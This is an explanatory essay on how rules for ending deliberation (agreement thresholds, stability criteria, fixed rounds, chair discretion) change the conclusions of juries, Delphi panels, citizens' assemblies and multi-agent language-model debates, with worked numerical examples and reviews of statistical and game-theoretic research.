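# How termination rules shape outcomes in consensus-seeking deliberation, human and AI

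## What a termination rule is and where groups use one

Deliberation is discussion in which people give reasons, listen to other people's and may change their minds. When a group deliberates to reach agreement, its termination rule determines when the deliberation ends and what counts as the result. A group may stop when enough members agree, when opinions stop changing, when time runs out, or when the chair has heard enough. Expert panels, juries and citizens' assemblies all use termination rules, as do the AI systems that researchers have built to mediate between people or to debate a question with each other.

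The choice of termination rule can change the group's conclusion. Suppose ten residents are discussing whether their town should close its main street to cars. In each round, they give their views, learn the others' views and may revise their own. In round 1, seven say yes. One of them changes her mind in round 2, leaving six, and two more follow her in round 3, leaving four, which is no longer a majority.

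| Termination rule | Ends after | Yes–no | What the organiser reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when 70% give the same answer | Round 1 | 7–3 | The group agreed to close the street |
| Stop when no more than one member changes answer between rounds | Round 2 | 6–4 | Views have settled, and the group is divided |
| Stop after three rounds | Round 3 | 4–6 | A majority is against closing the street |

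All three reports state the votes correctly. An organiser who stopped after round 1 would also miss the drift towards no, which appeared only in later rounds. The numbers are invented, and the example makes the generous assumption that people answer the same way whatever the rule is. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025) lists several ways in which experts on a panel may cut corners, including siding with the majority so that the study will end.

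### The five choices inside a rule

A termination rule such as "stop at 70%" combines five decisions: what to measure, how much of it is enough, when to check, who declares the result, and what happens if agreement never comes.

The residents' organiser checked for identical answers, which is easy when the answers are yes and no. With a rating scale, researchers have to decide how close answers must be to count as agreement. Of the 287 health studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed, 81% defined consensus as a percentage of members in agreement, but 45% counted two neighbouring points on the scale as the same answer, while 14% counted only a single point. Other researchers measure the spread of ratings. *The process of replication target selection in psychology*, a study of how psychologists choose which experiments to repeat, defined consensus as an interquartile range (the width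 of the middle half of the ratings) of 2 or less. Some designs have participants state whether they agree. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) had language models discuss a problem and indicate at each turn whether they agreed with the previous message.

The threshold is the share of members who must agree before the group declares agreement. In the health studies it was mostly 70%, 75% or 80%, and it ranged from 40% to 100%. Kaesberg and colleagues compared three levels: more than half, more than 66%, and everyone. A threshold can also apply to only one of the possible answers. Under Scotland's *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025*, a jury of fifteen may convict only if at least ten jurors favour a guilty verdict. Acquittal has no threshold, so six jurors who do not favour conviction are enough to acquit.

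The timing of checks can change the outcome even when the threshold is fixed. An organiser who applied the 70% test to the ten residents only after round 3 would find no agreement in either direction. Each additional check is another chance for a temporary swing in opinion to end the process. English law lets the threshold for a jury verdict fall as time passes. Under section 17 of the *Juries Act 1974*, the Crown Court may accept a verdict on which ten of twelve jurors agree, but only after at least two hours of deliberation, and only if the court thinks the time reasonable given the nature and complexity of the case. Until then, all twelve must agree.

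Whoever declares the result may have discretion or a stake in it. Before an English court accepts a guilty verdict by majority, the foreman must state in open court how many jurors agreed and how many dissented, which leaves little room for interpretation. Delphi researchers usually calculate whether their own panel has reached consensus, and they may want it to. The protocol *How to optimise creative art therapy to foster the mental health* fixed the number of rounds partly to limit the researchers' own role in bringing about consensus.

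The fallback outcome is what happens when a group fails to agree. Suppose nine of fifteen Scottish jurors favour conviction. Until the end of 2025, that simple majority would have been enough to convict. For new trials from 1 January 2026, conviction takes two thirds, and a jury that falls short must acquit, according to the Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict*. A United States federal jury split in the same proportion would have no verdict. Rule 31 of the federal criminal rules, reproduced in OpenJurist's *18 USC Appendix Rule 31*, requires unanimity. If the jurors cannot agree, the court may declare a mistrial and the government may try the defendant again. The fallback outcome therefore also determines what a member gains by holding out. Scottish jurors who oppose conviction secure an acquittal if there are enough of them, while a lone holdout on an American federal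 jury secures at most another trial.

*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) proposes a rule for debates between language models that makes all five choices explicit. After every round, another language model reads the debaters' latest positions and scores how closely they align, from 0 to 1. Using score patterns from earlier debates, a program estimates how likely that score would be in a debate that has converged and in one that has not. It divides the first likelihood by the second and adds the logarithm of the result to a running total. If the designer will tolerate a 5% rate of each kind of error (stopping too soon, or giving up on a group that has converged), the debate ends when the total reaches log(0.95/0.05), about 2.94, or falls to −2.94. In Morandi's worked example, a first-round score of 0.85 adds 4.71 and ends the debate as "consensus", while a score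 of 0.20 adds −3.93 and ends it as "no consensus". A score near 0.55 adds almost nothing, so the models debate again, up to a cap on rounds or time. Debates that reach the cap are labelled "capped". These labels disclose more about how a debate ended than most rules do, but the program returns an answer whichever label applies, so a user who copies the answer without its label cannot tell whether the models agreed or the debate reached the cap.

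### The main kinds of rule

Under an agreement rule, the group continues until it meets the threshold. Some groups never will, so organisers usually add a cap on the deliberation's length. Without a cap, every finished deliberation has ended in agreement, so a reader who sees only finished ones will think agreement is easier to reach than it is.

Stability means that opinions have stopped changing between rounds, whether or not members agree. *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* (MacFarlane and Zierhut, 2025) notes that researchers may define it, for example, as an average rating that moves by no more than 0.2 points. It adds that some scholars consider stability more important than the degree of consensus, and would stop when responses settle and only then measure agreement. A stability rule can therefore end a deliberation in firm disagreement,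 while an agreement rule would treat the same deliberation as unfinished. Many researchers combine the two. In *Identification of threshold concepts in the undergraduate orthodontics curriculum*, the researchers required 80% agreement in every round and, from round 2, answers that did not differ significantly from those of the previous round. On a small panel, a significance test will miss a good deal of real change, so passing it is weaker evidence of stability than it may seem. The researchers also capped the study at three rounds to keep experts from tiring and leaving.

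Some groups stop after a fixed number of rounds or a fixed period, whether or not they have reached consensus. Researchers who work this way, MacFarlane and Zierhut write, run the planned rounds and then ask what degree of consensus the panel achieved. The art therapy researchers chose three rounds and sought no particular degree of consensus, reasoning that urgency about reaching one can itself introduce bias. However, the last round may end while opinions are still changing, as could have happened with the ten residents. One compromise is a cascade of rules. *Preparing, conducting, and analyzing Delphi surveys* sets agreement and stability thresholds first, then a limit of eight weeks in case they aren't met. It argues that disagreement among experts is a valid and often instructive outcome.

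A termination rule can leave the decision to stop to a chair's judgement. The protocol *SPIRIT and CONSORT extensions for early phase dose-finding clinical trials*, for a project to write reporting guidance for such trials, leaves it to an executive committee. The committee expects to stop after two rounds, once ratings show consensus and stability, but may add a third after considering whether it would yield anything new. This is sensible, and a fixed formula would struggle to make that assessment. But the decision is hard for an outsider to check, because the committee can see which way opinion is leaning when it decides.

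A few processes never end. A standing consultation that accepts new votes indefinitely never produces a final result, so anyone who publishes its current tally has chosen a stopping point for that figure, even if they don't think of it that way.

How common each kind of termination rule is depends on the setting. Among the health studies in Schifano and Niederberger's review, 30% stopped after a set number of rounds, 23% on reaching consensus and 9% on reaching stability, with some studies using more than one criterion. The criterion was unclear or missing in the published articles for 46% of the studies.

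### Five settings

The Delphi method, which dates from the 1950s, draws a group judgement from experts who do not meet. They answer a questionnaire anonymously, receive a summary of the panel's answers, sometimes with comments, and answer again. The result is a statistic, such as a median rating with a measure of spread. Health care researchers use the method where the evidence is too thin to settle a question, for instance when writing clinical guidelines. Panels typically have 10 to 100 members. A Delphi normally ends after two or three rounds, either because the researchers planned that number or because enough items have met their definition of consensus.

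A jury of lay people hears the evidence in a trial and then deliberates in private, with no set number of rounds. It finishes when as many jurors agree as local law requires or, where the law allows for deadlock, when the judge accepts that too few will agree.

Citizens' assemblies bring together members of the public, usually chosen by lottery, to learn about a policy question, discuss it and make recommendations. The organisers generally fix the meeting dates in advance, so discussion ends on schedule and members vote on the results. *During the assembly*, part of a guide by DemocracyNext, which promotes assemblies, describes a vote on each recommendation, with 75–80% support needed for inclusion in the final report. *9. Collective decision making*, from the British participation charity Involve, calls for members to agree their recommendations collectively and, where relevant, for a minority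 report to record dissent.

An AI mediator is an AI system that drafts statements meant to win the agreement of a group of people. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known one, the Habermas Machine, from researchers at Google DeepMind. Participants write down their opinions. One language model drafts a batch of possible group statements, and another predicts how each participant would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as in an election and shows participants the leading statements, which they rank themselves. They then criticise the winner, and the system drafts a revised set for another vote. The cycle can repeat, but the organisers choose beforehand when it stops, so the level of agreement does not decide when mediation ends. The 2024 study used a single round of critiques. The election also picks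 whichever statement does best against the others, so it produces a winner even when the group is lukewarm about all of them.

In multi-agent debate, several language models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over multiple rounds. The aim is usually a more accurate answer than one model would give alone. Morandi notes that most designs run for a fixed number of rounds, two in an influential early version and three to five in later ones. Others stop when the models agree. Kaesberg and colleagues ended some debates as soon as enough models agreed on a solution. In other debates, the models began voting after the third turn and discussed for another round if they tied. They stopped any debate that was still undecided after five turns.

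### What "bias" can mean

Whether a termination rule biases a result depends on what one compares the result with. For a question with a known right answer, bias means that the rule leads the group to report wrong answers it would otherwise have avoided or caught. Stopping at unanimity can do this by accepting a wrong consensus, which is full agreement on an answer known to be incorrect. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) warns that AI agents may talk one another into a wrong answer, and that a rule that checks only for agreement will then accept it just as it would a right one.

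Juries and many Delphi panels decide questions that have a right answer, such as whether the defendant committed the crime or whether a treatment works, so they can be wrong. But nobody can check the answer at the time, which is why a jury or panel is needed.

Questions of value have no answer key, so nothing will later show that the ten residents were mistaken about what they want from their main street. Two other tests remain. One is private endorsement, which is whether members agree when asked in confidence. If seven residents raise their hands for closing the street but only five would confirm it on a secret ballot, the rule has counted something besides agreement, possibly conformity, which means moving towards the majority because it is the majority and not because of its reasons. The ballot needs careful wording, because people can sincerely accept a compromise that was nobody's first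 choice, and asking for first preferences would wrongly make their agreement look insincere.

The remaining test is whether another, equally defensible rule would have produced the opposite result. For the residents, it would have. The other rule must be equally defensible because some rule can overturn almost any close vote. A rule that an organiser adopts after seeing the answers, in order to keep them, does not qualify. A reversal shows that the published conclusion depends partly on the organiser as well as on the members, but it does not show which result was right.

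A result can pass either test and fail the other. If ten people vote sincerely and split six to four, they will confirm their votes in private, but a small change in the threshold would change the result from "agreed" to "divided". A group too intimidated to dissent will look unanimous and stable in every round, so none of the usual rules would reverse its result, and only asking members confidentially would reveal that they do not believe it.

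## How the moment of stopping can change a result

A termination rule can change a group's result through selection and through its effect on members' behaviour. Support for a proposal rises and falls between rounds, and if the rule stops the process at a high point, that high point becomes the result. This selection effect occurs even if no member knows the rule, so an analyst can measure it by applying several rules to one record of answers. Members who do know the rule may vote, argue or give way differently because of it. This effect is harder to measure because it requires running separate groups under different rules and comparing them.

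### Repeated looks at an unchanging opinion

Suppose that 65% of a large profession supports a new guideline and that this figure never changes. An organiser asks 20 randomly chosen members whether they support it and declares consensus if at least 14 (70%) say yes. Polling the whole profession would show no consensus, because true support is below the threshold. But small samples vary, and a random sample of 20 will include 14 or more supporters with probability 0.42.

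If the organiser tries up to three times, with a fresh panel of 20 each time, and stops at the first pass, all three panels fail with probability 0.58 × 0.58 × 0.58, or about 0.20. The organiser therefore declares consensus with probability 0.80, even though nobody has changed their mind and the organiser has counted every answer correctly. Panels that pass contain 15 supporters on average, so the organiser will also typically report 75% support, ten points above the true level.

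Most real panels keep the same members from round to round, which makes the looks less independent. If all 20 members repeated their first answers, the probability would stay at 0.42 through the second and third looks. If ten members never changed their answers and the other ten answered as if newly drawn each time, the probability would be 0.66. Real panels usually fall between 0.42 and 0.80, because people remember most of what they said last time but waver on some questions or read them differently on another day.

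### Optional stopping and the Bayesian reply

Optional stopping is the practice of looking at the results so far and then deciding whether to collect more data. It can make the p-value misleading. The p-value is the probability of seeing data at least as extreme as the actual data if there were no real effect, and researchers conventionally want it to be below 0.05. A researcher who gets 0.08, recruits more participants and tests again has a second chance of getting a low p-value by luck. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) calls this cheating.

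There is a serious argument, however, that the rule for stopping an experiment should not affect what its data show. *Differences Among Noninformative Stopping Rules Are Often Relevant to Bayesian Decisions* (Gandenberger, 2017) sets it up with two scientists who test the same drug. One wants the drug approved whether or not it works, and treats patients until the results look good or her money runs out. The other fixes the number of patients in advance. By coincidence, they treat exactly the same patients and get exactly the same outcomes. The two differ only in what they would have done had the data been different, so it is hard to see why the first scientist's data should show anything different about the drug, even though it seems obvious that a regulator should trust her less.

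Bayesian statistics, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief and updates them on evidence, backs the second intuition. Write θ for the unknown quantity, here the true level of support. The probability of a complete record of answers, given θ and a stopping rule, is a product of two parts:

P(record | θ, rule) = P(continuing and then stopping when the organiser did | answers) × P(answers | θ)

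The first part depends on the answers but not on θ, so it appears in both the numerator and denominator of Bayes' rule and cancels. Suppose the three panels produced 12, 13 and 14 supporters, for a total of 39 supporters and 21 others. The evidence about θ is then proportional to θ³⁹(1−θ)²¹, whether the organiser planned three rounds from the start or was waiting for a pass. The best single estimate is 39/60, or 65%. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) traces the general idea, that sound conclusions should not depend on the stopping rule, to work by Barnard in the 1940s.

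So the reply is correct about what it covers, and it is useful in practice because an organiser who publishes every round lets readers correct for much of the selection. But the reply doesn't change the 0.80, which is how often this procedure will announce consensus in a profession where support is 65%. A funder choosing between procedures has good reason to want that figure.

The reply also needs a starting belief, or prior, that someone actually holds. In *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, de Heide and Grünwald (2017) re-ran a simulation by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder that had seemed to settle the matter. Rouder generated data under two hypotheses and stopped each run when the odds reached 10 to 1 for either one or after 25 observations. He found that the final odds matched how often each hypothesis had produced the data. Among runs ending at about 3.5 to 1, for example,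 the favoured hypothesis had produced about 3.5 times as many as its rival. But Rouder drew the true effects from the same prior that the analysis assumed. Most researchers use default priors, which they choose for convenience and would not bet on. De Heide and Grünwald found that, with most of these, the odds no longer matched the frequencies when they checked particular values of the effect instead of averaging over the prior. Few people who run a panel could state a prior about its members' views that they would bet on.

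Three further conditions matter more for deliberation. The first is that the reader needs the whole record. If the organiser publishes only the last round, 14 out of 20, a reader who starts with no preference among values of θ will put the probability that true support is at least 70% at about 0.45. With all three rounds, the same reader will put it below 0.2. A reader who knows the rule and the number of rounds can recover part of the record by inferring that the two earlier panels each had 13 supporters or fewer. But then the likelihood is P(13 or fewer | θ)² × P(14 | θ), and the stopping rule no longer cancels out. Gandenberger makes the related point that the choice of stopping rule is itself evidence for a regulator who suspects that a company has hidden an unfavourable pilot study.

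The second condition is that the rule does not change people's answers. The cancellation works because P(answers | θ) is the same under both rules. If members agree more readily when they know that agreement will end the meeting, P(answers | θ) also depends on the rule, and publishing every round will not remove the effect. A reader would also need to know how much the rule changed the answers.

The third is that θ does not change. In the drug trial, each patient's outcome is evidence about the same fixed fact. But members of a group deliberate partly so that they can change their minds, so pooling early and late rounds may average current opinions with ones that members have since abandoned.

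Gandenberger argues that even when all the conditions hold, a Bayesian regulator may have reason to treat the two scientists differently. Companies learn how the regulator decides, so if it ignores stopping rules, more of them will keep testing until the data look good, and more useless drugs will pass. Demanding stronger evidence from such trials can be the better policy, even though the stopping rule doesn't change what the evidence from any one trial means. A journal or ministry that rewards panels for reaching consensus gives organisers a similar incentive.

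### When opinions move

When members influence one another, their opinions change from round to round, so the result can depend on when deliberation stops. Researchers in opinion dynamics have built simple models of how these changes depend on who listens to whom. Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025) review the main ones in *Opinion Dynamics*. In each, member i has a numerical opinion xᵢ(t) in round t, for example a rating from 0 to 100.

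In the DeGroot model, each member's next opinion is a weighted average of the group's current opinions:

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

The weight wᵢⱼ is how much member i listens to member j, and each member's weights add up to 1. If four members rate a proposal 80, 80, 80 and 20, the mean is 65. If everyone moves halfway towards the mean each round, the mean stays at 65 and the ratings converge on it. If only the dissenter moves, halfway towards 80 each round, the ratings converge on 80.

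| After revision | Gap between highest and lowest | Mean if all move halfway to the mean | Mean if only the dissenter moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 65 | 65 |
| 1 | 30 | 65 | 72.5 |
| 2 | 15 | 65 | 76.3 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 65 | 78.1 |

The gap shrinks at the same rate in both groups, so an organiser who stops once the ratings are within 15 points of each other will stop both after the second revision, with equally good agreement, and report 65 for one and 76.3 for the other. The timing affects how united the members look in both groups, but it changes the reported result only in the second. The organiser can't distinguish the two cases from the spread of ratings alone and needs to see who moved. Even then, the reason for the dissenter's move remains unclear, because she may have heard a good argument or may have been tired of being the odd one out.

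The Friedkin-Johnsen model adds an anchor, on the assumption that people don't entirely let go of the view they came with:

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + (1 − λᵢ) uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the member's own underlying view, usually her opening rating, and λᵢ, between 0 and 1, is how open she is to the others. If λᵢ = 1 for everyone, this is the DeGroot model. Suppose instead that all four members give half their weight to the group's mean and half to their opening rating. After one revision the ratings are 72.5, 72.5, 72.5 and 42.5, and they don't change after that. A stability rule would stop the group at the next check, with ratings still 30 points apart, while an agreement rule set at 15 points would keep the group going until it reached its cap.

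Anchors matter most when they are unequal. If the dissenter never moves (λ = 0) and the other three are completely open, adopting the group's mean each round, the mean falls from 65 to 53.8, 45.3 and then 39.0, on its way to 20. One stubborn member reverses the majority's verdict, and an organiser who stops early will never know this would have happened. The case is extreme, since it would be unusual for three people to give way to a fourth every time, but it shows why the opening majority is a poor guide to where a longer discussion would end.

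Bounded-confidence models assume that people ignore views too far from their own. In the Hegselmann-Krause version, each member moves to the average of all opinions within a distance r of hers, including her own:

xᵢ(t+1) = average of all xⱼ(t) with |xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)| ≤ r

In the Deffuant-Weisbuch version, members meet in random pairs and move part of the way towards each other if their ratings are within r of each other. With r = 30, the four members above never move, because the dissenter is 60 points away from everyone else. If a fifth member joins at 50, within 30 points of both sides, the ratings after one revision are 72.5 (three members), 62 and 35. After the second they are 69.9, 62.9 and 48.5, all within 30 points of each other, and after the third everyone is at 64.2. If the deliberation stopped after the first revision, the result would be a split, even though two more rounds would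 have brought complete agreement. If the fifth member had left before the first revision, the split would have been permanent.

These models are more useful for identifying a stopping rule's assumptions than for forecasting what a particular group will do. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) notes that researchers have validated the Friedkin-Johnsen model in experiments with small and medium-sized groups, which it says is unusual for models of opinion formation. But an organiser doesn't know the weights or the anchors during a live panel, and two or three rounds are too few to estimate them well.

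The averaging models also keep every opinion within the group's starting range, because members only ever average. Language models can move outside that range. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) had groups of three AI agents diagnose diseases from lists of symptoms. Each agent gave its probabilities for the leading candidates, read one neighbour's answer and revised, over five rounds. In some of the 90 runs, the probability of the correct disease rose above the highest figure any agent had given at the start. Pokharel and Dantu explain this with a hidden anchor, an internal belief that pulls on the agent's stated answer and may lie outside the starting range. For Llama-3.1-70B, a model with such anchors explained 44% of the variation in how opinions moved in runs held back for testing, against about 5% for the averaging models. For gpt-oss-20b,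 adding anchors made predictions worse than simple averaging. So whether the first round of answers limits the final result may depend on the kind of agent.

### Members who know the rule

So far the members have reacted to one another and ignored the stopping rule. *Deliberating Collective Decisions* (Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, 2018) studies committees whose members take the rule into account. Its model extends Wald's sequential test, in which one person decides when to stop gathering evidence that takes time or resources to collect, to a group that must decide this together.

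A committee must choose between two options, such as approving or rejecting a drug. New evidence arrives as long as the committee waits, and all members see it and interpret it the same way. Members dislike waiting, some more than others. At every moment, each member votes for one of the options or waits for more evidence. The committee stops as soon as the required number vote for the same option, so the voting threshold also determines how long the committee deliberates.

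Each member uses two cut-offs for the probability that the drug works. She votes to approve once the probability rises above the upper one, votes to reject once it falls below the lower one, and otherwise waits. Suppose three members have upper cut-offs of 70%, 80% and 95%. Under majority rule the committee approves when the probability reaches 80%, because two members are then satisfied. Under unanimity it waits for 95%. If the probabilities are right, one in five drugs approved at 80% will not work, compared with one in twenty at 95%, but reaching 95% takes longer.

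*Does Majority Rule Produce Hasty Decisions?* (Chan and Suen, 2012), an earlier paper that Chan and colleagues merged into theirs, explains why members may also hurry for strategic reasons. Suppose Ann leans towards approving a drug, Ben leans towards rejecting it, and Cat is so impatient that she will join either of them to end the meeting. Under majority rule, Cat and one other member can decide. Ben would like more evidence, but if he waits and the evidence swings a little towards approval, Ann and Cat may approve the drug on weak grounds. He therefore votes to reject early, while he can still get Cat's vote. Ann has the same worry about Ben. Each one's haste gives the other a reason to hurry, and in the extreme case deliberation ends almost immediately.

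Chan and Suen prove that under majority rule a single extremely impatient member can cause this collapse in a group of any size. A higher threshold protects against it, because one impatient member's vote is then not enough to decide the outcome. One extremely patient member cannot force the others to keep deliberating unless the rule requires unanimity. They also find that the same committee under the same rule can have more than one stable pattern of behaviour, because members take their time when they expect a long discussion and hurry when they expect others to hurry. A rule may therefore work well in one committee and badly in another with the same makeup.

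Higher thresholds are not always better. Chan and Suen say that supermajority rules tend to produce too much deliberation, and that most members prefer majority rule when they differ only in their preferences or only in their patience. The claim that unanimity is more accurate applies only to questions with a right answer, so it doesn't cover the ten residents and their main street. The incentive to settle quickly, before others settle the matter the wrong way, could still apply to them, since it requires only impatient members and a threshold low enough for those members' votes to decide the outcome.

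Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues (2022), in *Individual and Collective Information Acquisition*, tested the model on 254 participants in a laboratory at Princeton. Participants guessed which of two equally likely states, A or B, the computer had chosen. A display showed the probability of each state, updated as evidence came in. A correct guess paid $2, and every minute of watching cost 40 cents. Some participants played alone and others in groups of three, under majority rule or unanimity. Group members saw the same display and one another's choices, and all received the same payment. Because their interests were so closely aligned, the voting rule should have made no difference. The best policy for both individuals and groups was to stop when the probability of either state reached 81%. In half the treatments participants could stop at any time, and in the other half they chose a viewing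 time in advance.

| Who decided | Free to stop at any time: average confidence and time | Time chosen in advance: average confidence and time |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 77%, 34 seconds | 75%, 42 seconds |
| Majority of three | 73%, 23 seconds | 74%, 36 seconds |
| All three | 82%, 47 seconds | 76%, 40 seconds |
| Best policy in theory | 81%, 39 seconds | 72%, 30 seconds |

When groups could stop at any time, those under unanimity watched for twice as long as those under majority rule and ended nine percentage points more confident. When groups had to choose in advance when to stop, the gap in confidence shrank to two points. The number of votes required mattered mainly when members could vote to end the process at any time.

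To test whether the voting rules changed how people behaved, Reshidi and colleagues also assembled imaginary groups of three from the choices of people who had played alone, and applied each rule to them. Under unanimity, the imaginary groups matched the real ones, so the extra accuracy came simply from waiting for the most demanding member. Under majority rule, the real groups decided faster and less accurately than the imaginary ones, so being in a group with that rule had changed what people did. Reshidi and colleagues suggest that people like to have a say and, under majority rule, hurry to vote before two others settle the decision. Alternatively, members may have expected the others' standards to slip and lowered their own in response.

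Participants should have required the same confidence throughout a round, but they accepted less as it went on, so slower decisions were less accurate. This complicates the case for letting a group talk until it agrees, because some late agreement comes from people who have lowered their standards, and they can't be identified from the final vote count.

The sums were small, the rounds took less than a minute, and members learned from a display instead of from argument. Discussion may matter a good deal. Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity in groups that could or could not deliberate before voting. The rules produced clearly different outcomes in groups that could not deliberate, but the differences were much smaller in groups that could. When a group can deliberate, its decision may depend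 less on its voting rule than the committee model implies, at least when members can talk for as long as they need.

### A chair who chooses when to stop

Many committees let the chair end a discussion but give the chair only one vote on the decision. *Sequential Deliberation* (Lizzeri and Yariv, 2010), one of the papers that Chan and colleagues merged into theirs, models stopping and deciding separately. A jury or board needs a certain number of votes to stop deliberating, then a possibly different number to decide. Lizzeri and Yariv find that when deliberation is little burden to members, the voting rule for the decision can become irrelevant, because members who still disagree all think it worth continuing until the evidence unites them. The rule for ending deliberation still affects how long they take.

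Under unanimity, deliberation continues until the member who is hardest to satisfy agrees to stop, which gives committees a reason to want a chair. Chan and colleagues show that all members of a balanced committee would rather let a moderate chair decide when to stop than require unanimity. This result depends on the chair's preferences lying near the middle of the group's.

A chair with a stake in the outcome can often get the desired result by choosing when to stop. In the earlier example, panels of 20 are drawn from a profession with 65% support. A chair who wants consensus and can stop after any of three rounds will find one with at least 14 supporters with probability 0.80. A chair who wants to report disagreement will find a round with fewer than 14 with probability 0.93. Both chairs apply the same threshold to the same profession and can cite a genuine count. A chair can also shape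 opinions before any count. *Deliberations and Choices by Committees* (Fershtman and Segal, 2019) uses a model of social influence to show that how a chair consults the members can change her final decision.

In *Cloturing Deliberation*, Anesi and Safronov (2020) work out what a self-interested chair would do when evidence arrives slowly and there is a deadline. A committee is considering a reform that may be good or bad. Each round of discussion has some chance of producing proof if the reform is good and none if it is bad, so every round without proof makes the members more doubtful. Suppose they begin 60% confident that the reform is good, a good reform has a 30% chance of being proven in each round, and the committee will pass the reform if its confidence is above 50%. Confidence falls to 51% after one round without proof and to 42% after two, at which point the reform would fail.

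A chair who would favour a good reform will either call the vote at once, while the members are still hopeful, or let the discussion run past the point where they would vote no and call the vote as soon as proof appears. If no proof appears, she gives up when another round is no longer worth the time. She has no reason to call the vote after one round, because the committee will adopt the reform unless two rounds pass without proof, so a single round would take time without changing the result. An observer who saw only an immediate vote in favour could not tell whether the members were well informed or whether the chair had stopped them from becoming doubtful.

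Opponents of a reform can also exploit the timing. In the model, the status quo survives if the deadline passes without a vote. Members who dislike a reform, even a good one, may therefore block the vote until time runs out, as senators do in a filibuster in the United States Senate, where ending debate takes three fifths of the whole chamber. Once the stalling has begun, everyone would be better off dropping the reform at once to save time. But the supporters cannot credibly promise to vote it down, so the opponents keep talking. Changing the rule for ending debate changes both sides' incentives, and Anesi and Safronov find that a change meant to shorten deliberation can make it longer.

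## How the definition of agreement decides what a Delphi panel agreed on

After a Delphi panel's last round, the organisers have a table of ratings. They need a definition of agreement to decide which items the panel agreed on, so two organisers with the same table can publish different findings if their definitions differ.

### Measures of agreement

Suppose three panels of ten experts each rate a treatment from 1 (not important) to 9 (critical).

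| Panel | Ratings | Largest share on one point | Share scoring 7–9 | Median | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 7 | 80% | 10% | 6 | 0 |
| B | 1, 1, 2, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 40% | 70% | 8 | 7 |
| C | 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 40% | 80% | 7 | 1 |

Percentage agreement is the share of members who give the same answer, or whose answers fall in the same band of the scale. If 70% must choose the same point, only Panel A agrees. If 70% must rate the treatment highly, at 7 to 9, the other two panels pass and Panel A fails, even though its experts agree almost perfectly on a middling score. Panel B passes with three experts who think the treatment unimportant. To rule out cases like this, many researchers also require that fewer than 15% score 1 to 3, and Panel B fails that condition.

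The same thing happens with real ratings. *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus* reports an item on which 42% of experts answered "strongly agree" and another 42% "agree" in round 1. By round 3, half the experts chose each answer. A 70% threshold would have been met in round 1 if both answers counted as agreement, but in no round if only one did. With only one counted, agreement fell from 60% to 50% between rounds 2 and 3.

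The median, or middle rating, locates the panel's opinion but doesn't measure agreement. The divided Panel B has the highest median of the three. Boulkedid and colleagues (2011) reviewed 80 studies in *Using and Reporting the Delphi Method for Selecting Healthcare Quality Indicators*. Of the 62 that reported how they defined consensus, ten used the median alone and 22 combined it with percentage agreement. Eight used a rule from RAND and UCLA that can recognise agreement on a middling score. Under this rule, a panel of nine agrees if no more than two members score outside the band (1–3, 4–6 or 7–9) that contains the median.

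The interquartile range does measure closeness, though only among the middle half of the ratings. With a limit of 2, panels A and C agree and B does not. But if two of ten experts answered 1 and the other eight answered 9, the interquartile range would be 0.

Concordance coefficients describe agreement across a whole list of items. Kendall's W measures how similarly experts rank them:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

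Here m is the number of experts, n is the number of items, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each item's rank total and the average rank total. Suppose two experts rank three treatments X, Y, Z and a third ranks them X, Z, Y. The totals are 3, 7 and 8, so S is 14 and W is 0.78. If the third expert instead ranks them Z, Y, X, W falls to 0.11. Because W uses only ranks, it can equal 1 even if one expert thinks every treatment is vital and another thinks they are all useless.

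Kappa coefficients correct for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the observed rate of agreement and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Two experts might sort treatments into "important" and "unimportant" and agree on 80% of them. If each calls half the treatments important, kappa is 0.60. If each calls 80% important, they would agree on 68% by chance, and kappa drops to 0.38. Delphi panels often rate most items as important, so kappa can be low even when the experts' ratings rarely differ.

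### What health researchers use

Schifano and Niederberger found that 81% of health studies used percentage agreement, about a fifth used a median or mean, about a fifth used a measure of spread, and 2% used a coefficient such as Kendall's W. Some studies used several of these. The median percentage cut-off was 75%. In 12% of the studies, the article did not make clear which points on the scale counted as agreement, so a reader could not tell whether "75% agreement" on a five-point scale meant answers of 5 only or answers of 4 or 5.

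Researchers reported fixing the definition in advance in only 36% of the studies and afterwards in another 3%. The remaining 61% did not report when it was set. Practice across the field is probably worse than these figures suggest, because Schifano and Niederberger excluded studies without a clear definition. They dropped 194 of the 490 articles they read in full, either for that reason or because the study was not clearly a Delphi.

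Such exclusions can hide how often Delphi studies report consensus without having set a threshold beforehand. An earlier review, *Defining consensus* (Diamond, Grant and colleagues, 2014), covered a random sample of 100 Delphi studies from 2000 to 2009. Of these, 98 set out to assess consensus, but only 72 defined it. The most common definition was percentage agreement, and the median threshold was again 75%. In 86 studies the researchers concluded that the panel had reached consensus, but only 42 of those studies had set a threshold beforehand.

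### Nine definitions, one set of answers

In *How to reach agreement*, Webbe, Allin and colleagues (2023) measured how much the definition of agreement matters. They used two panels that had helped to draw up core outcome sets, which are agreed lists of results that every trial in a field should report. One panel dealt with gastroschisis, in which a baby is born with its bowel outside the abdomen, and the other with newborn care in general. Members, who included parents and clinicians, rated possible outcomes from 1 to 9 over three rounds. A meeting then chose 8 of 87 outcomes for the final gastroschisis set and 12 of 114 for the newborn care set.

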